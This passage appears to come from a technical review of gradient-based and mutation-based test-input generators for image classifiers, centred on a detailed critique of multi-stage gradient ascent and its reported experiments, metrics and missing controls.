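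The search starts from an image that all the networks place in the same class, *c*. It picks one network *j* at random, along with a neuron *n* that no test has yet activated, and climbs

$$\text{obj}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{k \neq j} F_k(\mathbf{x})[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(\mathbf{x})[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(\mathbf{x})$$

Here $F_k(\mathbf{x})[c]$ is the probability that network *k* gives to class *c*, and $f_n(\mathbf{x})$ is the activation of the chosen neuron. The first term keeps the other networks at their original answer, the second drives network *j* away from it, and the third raises the neuron's activation. The two λs set the relative weights of the terms. For example, if three networks each give "4" a probability of 0.9 and λ₁ is 1, the first two terms come to 1.8 − 0.9 = 0.9. If the search lowers network *j*'s probability to 0.2 without affecting the other two, they come to 1.6. The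 loop stops when network *j* disagrees with the rest.

As written, the third term stalls in the way described above. In most of their experiments, Pei and colleagues counted a neuron as active if its output exceeded zero, and an inactive ReLU neuron outputs exactly zero. The term therefore has zero gradient until the other two terms have changed the image enough to activate the neuron. This may be one reason they found some neurons in the later, fully connected layers very hard to activate. They left those layers out when they measured how long full coverage took.

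To keep images realistic, Pei and colleagues restrict the kind of change rather than its size. They devised three rules for images:

- The lighting rule brightens or darkens every pixel by the same amount, in whichever direction the average slope points.
- A second rule changes only the pixels inside one small rectangle, to imitate something blocking part of the lens.
- A third rule can only darken tiny patches, to imitate dirt on the lens.

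These rules limit the search. In the two-pixel example, the average of the slopes 2 and −1 is positive, so the lighting rule brightens both pixels. Brightening both by 0.1 raises the total by only 0.1, while the unrestricted first step raised it by 0.5. The neuron becomes active only after both pixels have brightened by more than 0.4. This is a large change to the image, but it resembles something a camera might record.

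In one of the paper's examples, a network correctly steers left on a road, but steers right towards a guardrail when the same scene is slightly darker. This failure is much more worrying than one caused by speckle, because roads get darker every evening. Still, subtracting the same number from every pixel only approximates dusk, which also brings headlights and deeper shadows. The rectangle rule is less convincing because it restricts where the gradient acts but not the pattern inside the rectangle, so the patch need not look like any real object.

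Rules can be stricter where a domain has a formal specification. For Android apps, the search could add entries to the file in which an app lists its permissions and components, but could not remove any, because a missing permission might stop the app from working. Malicious apps could still pass as harmless after a few additions. With 2,000 seeds per run, the search found disagreements for every kind of network, from 789 for one detector of malicious PDFs to 2,000 for each Android network.

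Pei and colleagues warn that the number of failures found is a poor measure of quality, because tiny changes to one failure can produce many more with the same cause. They included the neuron term to make the failures more varied. In three runs on MNIST, raising the weight on this term from 0 to 1 reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14% and increased the images' average distance from their seeds. They took the greater distance as a sign of diversity, but it could equally mean that activating inactive neurons produces stranger images.

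The method also can't detect an error that all the networks share, and it works poorly when they are too similar. Two networks whose training sets differed by a single image still made the same predictions after 1,000 steps. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Test4Deep*, dropped the extra networks and looked for images on which one network's prediction differed from its prediction on the seed. They reported 4.6% more failures on average than DeepXplore. But their version again assumes that the seed's label is still correct after the change, an assumption that comparing networks was meant to avoid.

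### Newer generators

Later work has kept the idea of suspicious neurons but moved away from pixel gradients. *White-Box Test Input Generation for Enhancing Deep Neural Network Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) presents a generator called SUNTest. They argue that when gradients are small, gradient-based tools produce nearly identical images. SUNTest instead applies one of ten ready-made changes at a time. Four add noise or alter random pixels, and the other six shift, rotate, brighten or blur the whole image.

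After each change, the program scores the image by adding up the activations of a random four-fifths of the suspicious neurons. Once it has found some failures, it also gives higher scores to images that activate the network differently from earlier ones. It keeps an altered image as the basis for the next change only if the score rises, and makes at most five attempts per seed. It prioritises changes that have worked well before. A zero gradient can't stall this search, because rotating an image may activate a neuron that no tiny change to its pixels would affect.

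Guo and colleagues compared SUNTest with three gradient-based generators on eight image networks, using 200 seeds each time. On average, SUNTest found between 100 and 310 more failures per network, and more kinds of error, such as reading a 3 as a 5. The choice of neurons still mattered even though SUNTest doesn't use gradients. When the researchers replaced the suspicious neurons with random ones, it found fewer failures on all eight networks.

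However, the gradient-based tool DLFuzz found 130 more failures on average than SUNTest when the seeds were images the network was already unsure about. This makes sense, because an image close to the border between two classes needs only a small change to cross it.

Shifts, blur and changes in brightness are closer than coordinated speckle is to what happens to real photographs. Yet SUNTest scored worse than DLFuzz on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far a set of images is from real ones. On CIFAR-10, SUNTest scored 69 and DLFuzz scored 2, where lower is closer. Guo and colleagues attribute SUNTest's higher score to larger changes such as rotation and consider the scores acceptable. Images that barely differ from real photographs will score well on this measure even if a camera could not have produced the difference.

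SUNTest also assumes that a modified seed keeps its label, although enough rotation turns a 6 into a 9. It selects all its suspicious neurons from a single layer near the output. Its score, like the average gradient in *DeepFault*, ignores how activity in one layer produces activity in the next.

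## Multi-stage gradient ascent on a pathway

Multi-stage gradient ascent (MGA) works through a network layer by layer. Hashemifar and colleagues designed it for pathways of suspicious neurons from every layer. They expected plain gradient ascent to fail on these pathways, because activating a neuron in a later layer can deactivate one in an earlier layer, and vice versa. MGA's objective for each layer therefore also includes the activations of all the layers before it.

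### How one target can switch off another

Suppose a network has two pixels and two first-layer neurons, A = max(0, $x_1$) and C = max(0, $x_2$). Both feed a second-layer neuron, B:

$$B = \max(0,\; 2C - A + 0.5)$$

The tester wants A and B to be active together, but A feeds B through a negative weight. If the pixels start at 0.5 and 0.3, A is 0.5 and B is 0.6. Gradient ascent on B alone darkens the first pixel and brightens the second until they reach 0 and 1. B then reaches its maximum of 2.5, but A falls to 0.

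Gradient ascent on the sum of A and B works better here. Brightening the first pixel raises A by as much as it lowers B, so that pixel stays at 0.5 while the second brightens to 1. A remains at 0.5 and B reaches 2. But this works only because the two effects cancel exactly. If the weight from A to B were −1.5, darkening the first pixel would raise the sum, and the search would again switch A off.

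### The algorithm

MGA needs a trained network, labelled test images, a list of target neurons in each layer and a step size. For each test image, the published pseudocode does the following:

1. Run the network on the image. If the classification is wrong, make no more changes to this image.
2. Compute the objective for the first layer and its gradient with respect to the pixels.
3. Move the pixels by the gradient times the step size.
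4. Force the pixels back into the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each later layer in turn.
6. Save the image and return to step 1, up to a set number of passes.

The search takes only one step per layer in each pass, although its name suggests that it finishes with one layer before starting the next. Each step changes the activations in every layer, so the program has to run the network again before computing the next gradient, but the pseudocode shows only the run in step 1.

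Let $a_l$ be the total activation of the target neurons in layer $l$. The objective for that layer is

$$J_l = a_l + \sum_{l'=1}^{l-1}\left(a_{l'} - |a_l - a_{l'}|\right)$$

The first term rewards activity in the current layer. The sum rewards activity in each earlier layer, but subtracts the gap between that layer and the current one. The paper writes this as a loss, with all the signs reversed, and the pseudocode correctly subtracts the gradient of the loss from the image. The accompanying text describes adding the gradient, which would lower the activations. The published formula also has only one activation per layer and doesn't specify how to combine several target neurons, though the simplest reading is to add their activations.

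For the first layer, the objective is just $a_1$. For the second, it is $a_1 + a_2 - |a_2 - a_1|$, which is twice the smaller of the two activations. In the example, each pass therefore takes one step to raise A, then another to raise whichever of A and B is lower. With a step size of 0.1, the search proceeds as follows:

| After pass | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
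| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Further passes change nothing. MGA has made A twice as active as it was in the original image, which neither of the other searches did. But A's activation falls during the first pass, so stopping there would leave A less active than it was at the start.

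### What the objective rewards

Hashemifar and colleagues intend the objective to keep the earlier layers active while the search works on a later one. Some algebra on the published formula shows that it mainly rewards balance between layers. Each term in the sum equals twice the smaller of the two activations, minus $a_l$. There are $l - 1$ such terms, so

$$J_l = (2 - l)\,a_l + 2\sum_{l'=1}^{l-1}\min(a_l, a_{l'})$$

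Suppose the search is working on the fourth layer, and the four activations are 2, 3, 1 and 5. The objective is then −2 × 5 + 2 × (2 + 3 + 1) = 2. The table shows how the objective changes when one layer's activation changes. The last column is for a variant in which the sum runs up to $l$ instead of $l - 1$, so it also includes the current layer.

| Activations in layers 1 to 4 | Objective | Variant |
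|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 1, 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 2, 3, 1, 6 (fourth layer raised) | 0 | 6 |
| 2, 3, 2, 5 (third layer raised) | 4 | 9 |

Increasing the activation of the strongest layer lowers the objective, while increasing that of the weakest raises it. Once the current layer is more active than all the earlier ones, each further unit of activation changes the objective by $2 - l$, which is zero for the second layer and negative from the third layer on. In the variant, the change is $3 - l$, which is negative from the fourth layer on. Under either version, a step meant to activate a deep layer can suppress it.

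Overall activity still counts. Raising all four layers by 1 leaves the gaps unchanged and raises the objective from 2 to 6.

The objective protects an earlier layer only if that layer's activation is lower than the current layer's. Suppose the search is on the third layer, and the activations are 5, 4 and 1. The objective is −1 + 2 × (1 + 1) = 3. If the first layer drops from 5 to 2, the objective is still 3. Whenever the current layer is the weakest, the objective reduces to $l$ times its activation, and the search becomes plain gradient ascent on that layer. Layers that are hard to activate will often be the weakest, so the protection can be missing when it would be most useful.

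Because the networks in the experiments use ReLUs, a layer's step can also stall, as described earlier, if all its target neurons output zero.

Even a perfect balance between layers doesn't guarantee that every target neuron is active, because five neurons with activations of 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0 have the same total as five neurons at 2 each. A tester who needs the whole pathway active would have to check each neuron after every step and undo any step that switches one off.

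Comparing activations between layers also makes the search depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose all the weights and biases leading into the third layer of a ReLU network are multiplied by 10, and the weights leading out of it are divided by 10. The network would classify every image as before, but the third layer's activations would be ten times as large. The activations in the example would become 2, 3, 10 and 5, so the third layer would no longer be the weakest and the objective would stop increasing its activations. MGA could therefore produce different test images for two networks that behave identically. Dividing each layer's total by its average on real images would remove this problem.

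### Stopping and limiting the changes

MGA never tries to change the classification directly, but the check in step 1 makes it stop altering an image once the network misclassifies it. This avoids unnecessary changes, but the search can stop before the pathway is active, especially if the seed was already close to the border between two classes. A misclassification alone therefore doesn't show that the pathway was active, and Hashemifar and colleagues measure pathway activation separately.

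The stopping rule affects realism too. Images that the network continues to classify correctly go through the most passes, so they are likely to end up furthest from their seeds. The method checks the classification only once per pass, so if the second layer's step causes a misclassification, the steps for the remaining layers still run. They may push the image further into the wrong class or bring it back to the right one.

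The pseudocode saves a copy of the image after every pass, so a seed that first fails after the fourth pass would contribute four images, three of which the network still classifies correctly. But the paper reports one synthesised input for each correctly classified seed (9,631 for the five-layer digit network), so the program used in the experiments probably saved only the last image.

The pseudocode limits the changes only by keeping pixel values between 0 and 1. The paper calls this step "normalizing", which could mean clipping or rescaling. If an update takes one pixel to 1.2, clipping sets that pixel to 1 and leaves the others alone. Rescaling divides the whole image by 1.2, which makes all the other pixels a sixth darker and may undo some of the activation the search has just gained.

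The experiments also capped distance, at 0.006 for the digit networks and between 0.01 and 0.04 for the CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 0.1 for *DeepFault*. The cap can't have applied to the total change, because 0.006 of the brightness range is only about 1.5 of the 255 levels, and the most altered pixel in the synthesised digits moved by 44 to 47 levels on average. If the cap applied to each step, a pixel could move that far in about thirty steps in the same direction. A tester who wants to keep the final image close to the seed therefore needs a separate limit on the total change.

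### Assumptions and missing checks

MGA needs a gradient from the target neurons back to the input, so the network must be differentiable and the input continuous. ReLUs and the absolute values in the objective have corners where the slope is undefined, but software can choose a slope there. Words, user IDs and product types are a more serious obstacle because one can't be changed gradually into another. The method also covers only feed-forward classifiers, not recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, or models that predict a continuous value, such as a steering angle.

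The method also assumes that the network has learned meaningful features. Hashemifar and colleagues concede that this may not hold if the network is undertrained or has fitted the noise in its training data too closely. The search may then exploit background noise instead of features of the object. This is awkward for a method intended to find badly trained parts of a network. An image full of noise that the network has wrongly learned to rely on exposes a real flaw, but the flaw may have little effect if such noise never occurs in use.

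MGA has no built-in check on whether its changes look natural, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. One of the three remedies they suggest is to measure the distance from the seed, but this can't distinguish coordinated speckle from ordinary camera noise of the same size. Another is to adjust the search according to how the model responded to earlier inputs, but those responses are a poor guide to realism, since a network can assign a class to meaningless noise with high confidence.

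Their remaining suggestion, statistical anomaly detection, is more promising if the detector doesn't depend on the neurons that the search is manipulating. *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) presents a detector that monitors critical paths inside the network, on the grounds that abnormal inputs usually activate them differently. The detector finds these paths with an evolutionary search and combines their results by voting. The paper reports high accuracy on a broad range of anomalies. But MGA deliberately changes the activity along a pathway, so a detector that monitored the same pathway could flag a natural-looking image simply because the search had succeeded. A detector built on a separate network would give more independent evidence.

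### Other path-guided generators

Other researchers have used pathways to guide the search without trying to maximise the activation of the neurons in them. In *DeepCNP*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) construct decision paths from training data and generate test cases by aligning one path with another. They base the paths on the distribution of each neuron's outputs, and argue that activation thresholds chosen from experience make tests less certain. Guo and colleagues also derive their thresholds from these distributions. MGA's experiments used a threshold of zero, so they counted outputs of 0.01 and 10 equally.

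DeepCNP selects seeds that are easy to align with the path under test, because mutating randomly chosen seeds tends to produce many invalid test cases. These seeds should need smaller changes, which may help keep the results natural. Its targets also have a firmer basis in real data than MGA's, which may combine neurons that were never active on the same image. But an image can match the internal activity that training data produces without resembling any of that data.

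Alignment in particular risks changing the input's correct label. If the tester starts from an image of a 4 and aligns the image's path with one typical of 9s, the search may turn the 4 into a legible 9.

Huang, Sun and colleagues, in *Neuron Semantic-Guided Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks Fuzzing* (2024), compare pathways by what their neurons detect. They point out that several neurons in the same layer often respond to the same feature, such as a bird's crest. Two pathways can therefore contain different neurons but represent much the same reasoning, so a test that moves from one to the other may reveal little. This redundancy could also affect MGA, because the most suspicious neurons in a layer may all detect the same feature.

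The tool NSGen first uses a captioning model to describe each neuron in words, based on the 15 images that activate it most. For a given image, it then finds the neuron that contributed most to the classification in each of five or ten selected layers. It combines these neurons' descriptions with the predicted class labels in a sentence of the form "a photo of ... with ...". Finally, it uses CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts, to turn the sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

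NSGen makes random changes to a seed and keeps the new image if its sentence differs enough from the seed's. It compares the two using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For CIFAR-10, the similarity must fall below 0.81. The search therefore favours images that the network classifies for different reasons, whether or not any neuron becomes more active. In tests on three types of network and four image collections, Huang and colleagues report that NSGen triggered 21.4% to 61.2% more faults than the best existing coverage criterion.

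To limit unnatural results, NSGen uses familiar image changes, including blur, rotation, brightness and style transfer. It also requires that fewer than 20% of the pixels change, and that no pixel changes by more than 40% of the brightness range. If applied strictly, these rules would exclude most of the tool's changes, since brightening a photograph alters nearly every pixel. The program may therefore apply them more loosely than the paper describes.

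Even the strict version would allow some very artificial images. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 1,024 pixels, so brightening 200 scattered pixels by 100 levels each would satisfy both limits. Changes may also build up, because NSGen adds each accepted image to its pool of seeds and, according to its pseudocode, compares each new image only with the seed it came from. After several rounds, an image could differ from the original photograph by far more than either limit allows.

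## What the multi-stage experiments show

Hashemifar and colleagues compared MGA with two simpler methods on six small image classifiers. *DeepFault* targets the most suspicious neurons in the whole network. Single-stage ascent targets a suspicious pathway, as MGA does, but adds up the gradients of the pathway's neurons instead of working through the layers in turn. MGA caused far more misclassifications than either method, but it also changed the images more than *DeepFault* did. The published figures give little support to the claim that the pathways caused the errors.

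### Networks and settings

Three of the networks classify MNIST digits and have only fully connected layers. The other three classify CIFAR-10 photographs and begin with four convolutional layers, which apply the same small sets of weights at every position in the image.

| Network | Fully connected hidden layers | Weights and biases | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST_1 | 5 of 30 neurons | 27,420 | 9,631 |
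| MNIST_2 | 6 of 25 neurons | 22,975 | 9,581 |
| MNIST_3 | 8 of 20 neurons | 18,680 | 9,512 |
| CIFAR_1 | 4 of 128 neurons | 411,434 | 7,066 |
| CIFAR_2 | 2 of 256 neurons | 724,010 | 7,413 |
| CIFAR_3 | 1 of 512 neurons | 1,250,858 | 7,634 |

Because every seed is an image that the network classified correctly, accuracy starts at 100%, and any lower figure is due to the search.

The researchers chose target neurons with three formulas, Tarantula, Ochiai and Barinel, and set *k* to 1, 5 or 10 for MNIST and to 10, 30 or 50 for CIFAR-10. Each method ran in 54 settings, 18 for each formula. For the same *k*, *DeepFault* targets fewer neurons than the pathway methods, which select *k* neurons in every layer. On MNIST_3 with *k* = 10, for example, *DeepFault* targets 10 neurons, compared with 80 for the pathway methods.

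### Accuracy on the synthesised images

Averaging the published accuracies over the 18 settings for each formula gives the following:

| Method | Tarantula | Ochiai | Barinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepFault* | 62% | 72% | 62% |
| Single-stage ascent | 61% | 59% | 59% |
| MGA | 33% | 27% | 27% |

Lower accuracy means the search caused more errors. MGA produced the lowest accuracy in 50 of the 54 settings, and all four exceptions were on MNIST_1. The gap was widest on CIFAR_3. With Ochiai and *k* = 50, that network classified 99.56% of *DeepFault*'s images correctly, compared with 67.89% for single-stage ascent and 15.03% for MGA.

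Adding targets usually made the simpler methods less effective at lowering accuracy. On MNIST with Tarantula, average accuracy under single-stage ascent rose from 44% at *k* = 1 to 75% at *k* = 10. MGA became more effective with more targets, at least on CIFAR-10, where average accuracy with Ochiai fell from 26% at *k* = 10 to 17% at *k* = 50. Hashemifar and colleagues think that exciting many neurons at once is too hard to optimise, and that MGA makes the problem manageable by taking the neurons in stages.

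The study also reports cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. When a network misclassifies an image, that probability is below one half, so the loss is above 0.69. In the CIFAR_3 example, the network misclassified 85% of MGA's images, so the average loss must be at least 0.59, but the published figure is 0.0363. The researchers may have divided by the batch size. The printed losses can't be averages per image, so accuracy is the safer measure.

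Part of MGA's lead over *DeepFault* may come from a weak baseline. In the original paper, *DeepFault* with Ochiai and one target neuron reduced accuracy to 16% on a network with the same layout as MNIST_1. In Hashemifar and colleagues' experiments, it reduced accuracy to only 54%, while MGA reached 47% at *k* = 1. With ten targets and the layout of MNIST_3, *DeepFault* reduced accuracy to 13% in the original paper but 78% in theirs, where MGA reached 24%. The studies aren't directly comparable, since the original used leaky ReLUs and far fewer images. With the plain ReLUs that Hashemifar and colleagues used, *DeepFault*'s inactive targets would have contributed nothing to the gradient.

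The researchers tested MGA on four more image collections, using the CIFAR_2 design with Tarantula and *k* = 50. Accuracy fell to 36% on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), 35% on FER2013 (facial expressions), 20% on GTSRB (German traffic signs) and 43% on Caltech101 (objects in 101 classes). They published no results for the other two methods on these collections, so it isn't clear whether a simpler search would have done as well.

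### The headline figure

The paper's abstract gives MGA a "fault detection rate" of 96.75%, against 89.90% for *DeepFault*. This sounds like the share of known faults that each method found, but the study had no list of known faults. The figures come from a table with two shares for every setting. If A means that a synthesised image activates the flagged pathway and M means that the network misclassifies it, the shares are

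$$C = P(A) \qquad F = P(A \mid M)$$

C is the share of all synthesised images that activated the pathway, and F is the share of misclassified images that activated it. The paper describes F as the number of failed tests divided by the number of all tests, but that cannot be right, because on MNIST_1 with Tarantula and *k* = 10, F is 100% while the network misclassified 66% of MGA's images. The mean of F over the 18 settings matches both headline figures to within 0.01 percentage points.

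A method can therefore score highly while finding almost no failures. In the CIFAR_3 example above, *DeepFault* caused only about 34 misclassifications from 7,634 seeds, but it scored 100% because every misclassified input activated the target neurons. MGA caused about 6,490 misclassifications and scored 99.62%.

Measuring a true detection rate requires faults whose locations are already known. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024) describes such a test of four tools that look for the parts of a deep-learning program most likely to be causing its poor performance. The benchmark combined real faults with ones researchers had injected. Different fixes can improve a model equally well, so the study also searched for alternative fixes and scored the tools against those.

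The headline also compares each method's best formula, which is Tarantula for MGA and Ochiai for *DeepFault*. The full set of averages for F is less favourable to MGA:

| Method | Tarantula | Ochiai | Barinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepFault* | 34.4% | 89.9% | 34.4% |
| Single-stage ascent | 66.9% | 60.6% | 46.2% |
| MGA | 96.8% | 60.8% | 50.8% |

MGA is meant to activate pathways that single-stage ascent cannot, and C measures this directly. MGA raised the average C from 66% to 97% with Tarantula and from 46% to 51% with Barinel, while with Ochiai both methods averaged 61%. Yet MGA caused fewer errors with Tarantula, where it activated the most pathways, than with Ochiai or Barinel.

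### A low bar for activation

The study's description of when a pathway counts as active is ambiguous, but the most likely reading is that at least one flagged neuron in every layer must have an output above zero. For MGA with Ochiai on MNIST_1, C rises from 1.3% at *k* = 1 to 97% at *k* = 5 and 100% at *k* = 10, whereas adding neurons would make the condition harder to meet if every flagged neuron had to be active.

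An increase like this needs no successful search. Suppose that each neuron has an even chance of being active on any image, independently of the others. In a network with five hidden layers, the probability that every layer has at least one active neuron among its *k* flagged ones is

$$(1 - 0.5^k)^5$$

This is 3% for *k* = 1, 85% for *k* = 5 and 99.5% for *k* = 10. Real neurons aren't independent, but the example shows how quickly the condition becomes easy to meet as *k* grows. On MNIST with *k* = 10, C is at least 98.9% for every network, method and formula, so a third of the MNIST settings can't be used to distinguish the methods.

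On CIFAR-10 the differences are larger. C is at least 99% in every setting for MGA with Tarantula, but zero at every *k* for *DeepFault* with the same formula on CIFAR_2 and CIFAR_3. Part of this gap may come from how the researchers scored *DeepFault*. Some layers may contain none of its targets, and the researchers don't explain how they count a pathway in that case. They also don't report how many unaltered seeds already activated each pathway, which would show how much the search added.

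### Activation and failure

If excited pathways caused the errors, images that activated a pathway should fail more often than images that did not. The published shares make it possible to check this. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(M \mid A) = \frac{F \cdot P(M)}{C}$$

For MGA with Tarantula, C is far enough below 100% for a useful comparison in only three of the main settings, all on MNIST with *k* = 1. It is also low enough on Fashion-MNIST.

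| Network | Activated the pathway | Failure rate if activated | Failure rate if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST_1 | 91% | 54% | 34% |
| MNIST_2 | 74% | 63% | 74% |
| MNIST_3 | 82% | 71% | 86% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 80% | 59% | 86% |

Only MNIST_1 shows the expected pattern. In the other three cases, images that activated the pathway were less likely to fail. MGA's stopping rule may explain some of this, since a misclassification can end the search before the pathway is active. The results could therefore be compatible with a causal role for the pathway, but they provide no evidence for one. *DeepFault* shows a much clearer link between activation and failure in some settings. On MNIST_2 with Ochiai and one target neuron, 70% of the images that activated the target failed, compared with 32% of the others.

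In other settings, many images failed but almost none activated the pathway. On CIFAR_2 with Barinel and *k* = 10, MGA reduced accuracy to 20.41%, although only about one in 7,413 of its images activated the pathway. On MNIST_2 with Barinel and *k* = 1, two thirds of the images failed and none activated the pathway.

These two examples need some caution because the published tables seem inconsistent. Accuracy and loss are identical for Ochiai and Barinel in both settings, which suggests that the two formulas led to the same images. If they selected the same targets, C should be identical too, but it differs on CIFAR_2, where it is 5.36% for Ochiai. The researchers may have measured activation in a separate run or against different pathways. Whichever figure is right, about 95% or more of the CIFAR_2 images did not activate the pathway, so its activation can't account for most of the errors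 there.

The opposite also happened. In the CIFAR_3 example, all of *DeepFault*'s images activated its targets, and the network still classified 99.56% of them correctly.

Hashemifar and colleagues nevertheless report rank correlations of 0.90 to 1 between pathway activation and failed tests. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the settings in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. But the study's measure of failed tests is F, which is itself a measure of activation and is part of C:

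$$C = F \cdot P(M) + P(A \mid \text{not } M) \cdot P(\text{not } M)$$

When 70% of the images fail, F has a weight of 0.7 in C, so the two will tend to rise together. Both also reach their ceiling of 100% in six of the nine settings for MGA with Tarantula on MNIST.

Correlating C with F reproduces the published coefficients in the table below. The last column instead gives the correlation between C and the share of images the network misclassified.

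| Method (with Tarantula) | Dataset | Published correlation | Correlation with actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepFault* | MNIST | 0.99 | −0.60 |
| Single-stage ascent | MNIST | 0.92 | −0.73 |
| MGA | MNIST | 1.00 | −0.06 |
| MGA | CIFAR-10 | 0.97 | 0.68 |

For the two simpler methods on MNIST, settings with more activation had fewer failures. A larger *k* made the condition for activation easier to meet and the search less effective. MGA's correlation on CIFAR-10 is still positive, but it rests on differences in C, which varies only between 99.09% and 100% there. With nine settings per row, none of these coefficients is precise.

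### How much the images changed

MGA also made larger changes than *DeepFault*. The researchers measured changes to the MNIST images in brightness levels, from 0 (black) to 255 (white). In the table, "total change" is the sum over all 784 pixels and "largest change" is the change to the most altered pixel, both averaged over the images.

| *k* | Total change, *DeepFault* | Total change, MGA | Largest change, *DeepFault* | Largest change, MGA |
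|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,280 | 10,345 | 25 | 44 |
| 5 | 6,116 | 12,871 | 25 | 47 |
| 10 | 6,150 | 13,637 | 25 | 47 |

*DeepFault*'s largest change to any pixel was its limit, a tenth of the brightness range, while MGA changed some pixels by nearly twice as much. At *k* = 10, MGA's total change was 2.2 times as large as *DeepFault*'s. These figures contradict Hashemifar and colleagues' claim that the two methods' images are comparably close to the originals. Because coordinated pixel changes add up, a method that may change an image twice as much should cause more errors, whichever neurons it targets.

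The image quality of single-stage ascent is harder to judge because the paper's comparison leaves it out. The researchers let this method change MNIST pixels by up to half the brightness range. The comparison also gives no distances for any method on CIFAR-10, where MGA's lead was most consistent. On two of the extra collections, the changes were very large. The most altered pixel moved by an average of 108 levels on Fashion-MNIST and 158 levels (62% of the range) on FER2013.

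### Measures of naturalness

For CIFAR-10, the researchers judged image quality with two standard scores. Both use Inception, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. To calculate the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a program runs a set of real images and a set of synthesised ones through Inception and records the activations in a late layer. It summarises each set by the mean μ of these activations and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how they vary together. With *r* for real and *s* for synthesised images,

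$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_s \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_s - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_s)^{1/2}\right)$$

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one activation, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the activation had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the real images, and a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 on the synthesised ones, the FID would be 9 + 1 = 10. Two sets with the same means and covariances score 0.

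MGA's images scored between 49 and 50, and *DeepFault*'s between 41 and 43, so *DeepFault*'s were closer to real photographs. Hashemifar and colleagues acknowledge that *DeepFault* produced the better images. Most of the gap comes from Ochiai, with which *DeepFault* scored 32 and MGA 50. With Tarantula the scores were 47 and 48. *DeepFault* also caused the fewest errors on CIFAR-10 with Ochiai, so its better score with that formula may mean only that it barely changed many of the images.

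FID scores a whole set of images, so it can't identify which ones are unnatural. A set with a few ruined photographs and many untouched ones could score the same as a set where every photograph has a faint speckle. FID also doesn't measure whether each image still matches its seed's label.

The other measure, the inception score, rewards a set of images that Inception classifies confidently and that covers many classes:

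$$\text{IS} = \exp\left(\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\text{KL}\big(p(y \mid \mathbf{x}) \,\|\, p(y)\big)\right]\right)$$

Here $p(y \mid \mathbf{x})$ is the set of class probabilities that Inception gives to one image, and $p(y)$ is the average of these over all the images. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much $p(y \mid \mathbf{x})$ differs from $p(y)$. The lowest possible score is 1, which occurs when Inception gives every image the same probabilities. Nearly all the scores in the study are 1.00, with a standard deviation of 0.00.

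This is probably an error in the calculation. If the score were correct, Inception could not tell a synthesised frog from a synthesised lorry, which is hard to believe when the images started as photographs from ten different classes. One possible error is computing the score for one image at a time. The average class probabilities are then the same as the image's own, so the result is always exactly 1. Either way, the score does not show which method's images are more natural.

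### Controls that would settle the matter

The results could mean that MGA finds real weaknesses by exciting suspicious pathways, or that it causes errors because it takes many steps and changes the images a lot. An experimenter could test this by running both MGA and single-stage ascent on suspicious and random pathways, with the same number of neurons per layer, the same number of steps and the same limit on the total change. If MGA caused as many errors with random pathways as with suspicious ones, the suspiciousness scores would have contributed nothing. If it caused more errors than single-stage ascent even on random pathways, the layer-by-layer search would be useful as an attack but would not help to locate faults.

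The random control matters because, in the original *DeepFault* experiments, exciting just one randomly chosen neuron lowered accuracy to 59%, 49% and 39% on the three MNIST networks. Hashemifar and colleagues' comparison includes no randomly chosen pathways, and their statistical tests can't substitute for that control. On CIFAR-10, every accuracy for MGA was lower than every accuracy for the other two methods with the same formula. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a larger change to the images could produce the same result.

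Experimenters could also define activation more strictly, by requiring every target neuron to exceed its own average on real images, and report how many unaltered seeds already meet that condition. The coverage figures would then show how much of the coverage came from the search.

Testing whether a flagged pathway is faulty requires a network with a known fault. For example, an experimenter could train a digit classifier on data in which every 7 with a small white square in one corner is labelled "1". A successful method should flag neurons that respond to the square, and the images it synthesises from ordinary 7s should start to show the square.

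People would also need to label a sample of the synthesised images without knowing the seeds' labels, to find out how many apparent errors are correct classifications of altered digits.

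## Keeping the search near natural inputs

MGA does little to keep its images natural. Researchers who visualise neurons had already faced this problem, and they address it with a natural prior, a constraint or trained model that keeps the search near natural-looking inputs. A weak prior only discourages extreme or speckled pixels, while a strong one limits the search to images that a trained generator can produce. Most of these priors would work for a pathway as well as for one neuron, because they affect how the search moves without restricting its target.

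### Penalties, blurring and random shifts

The simplest priors subtract a penalty from the activation:

$$\mathbf{x}^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{x}} \; a(\mathbf{x}) - \lambda R(\mathbf{x})$$

Here R is high for images that look unnatural in some measurable way, and λ sets the weight given to R. Simonyan and colleagues used the sum of the squared pixel values as R. For the two-pixel neuron used earlier, the unpenalised search ended at (1, 0) with an activation of 1.5. With this penalty and λ = 2, the slope for the first pixel becomes 2 − 4$x_1$, which reaches zero at 0.5. The search then stops at (0.5, 0), a less extreme image, but the activation there is only 0.5.

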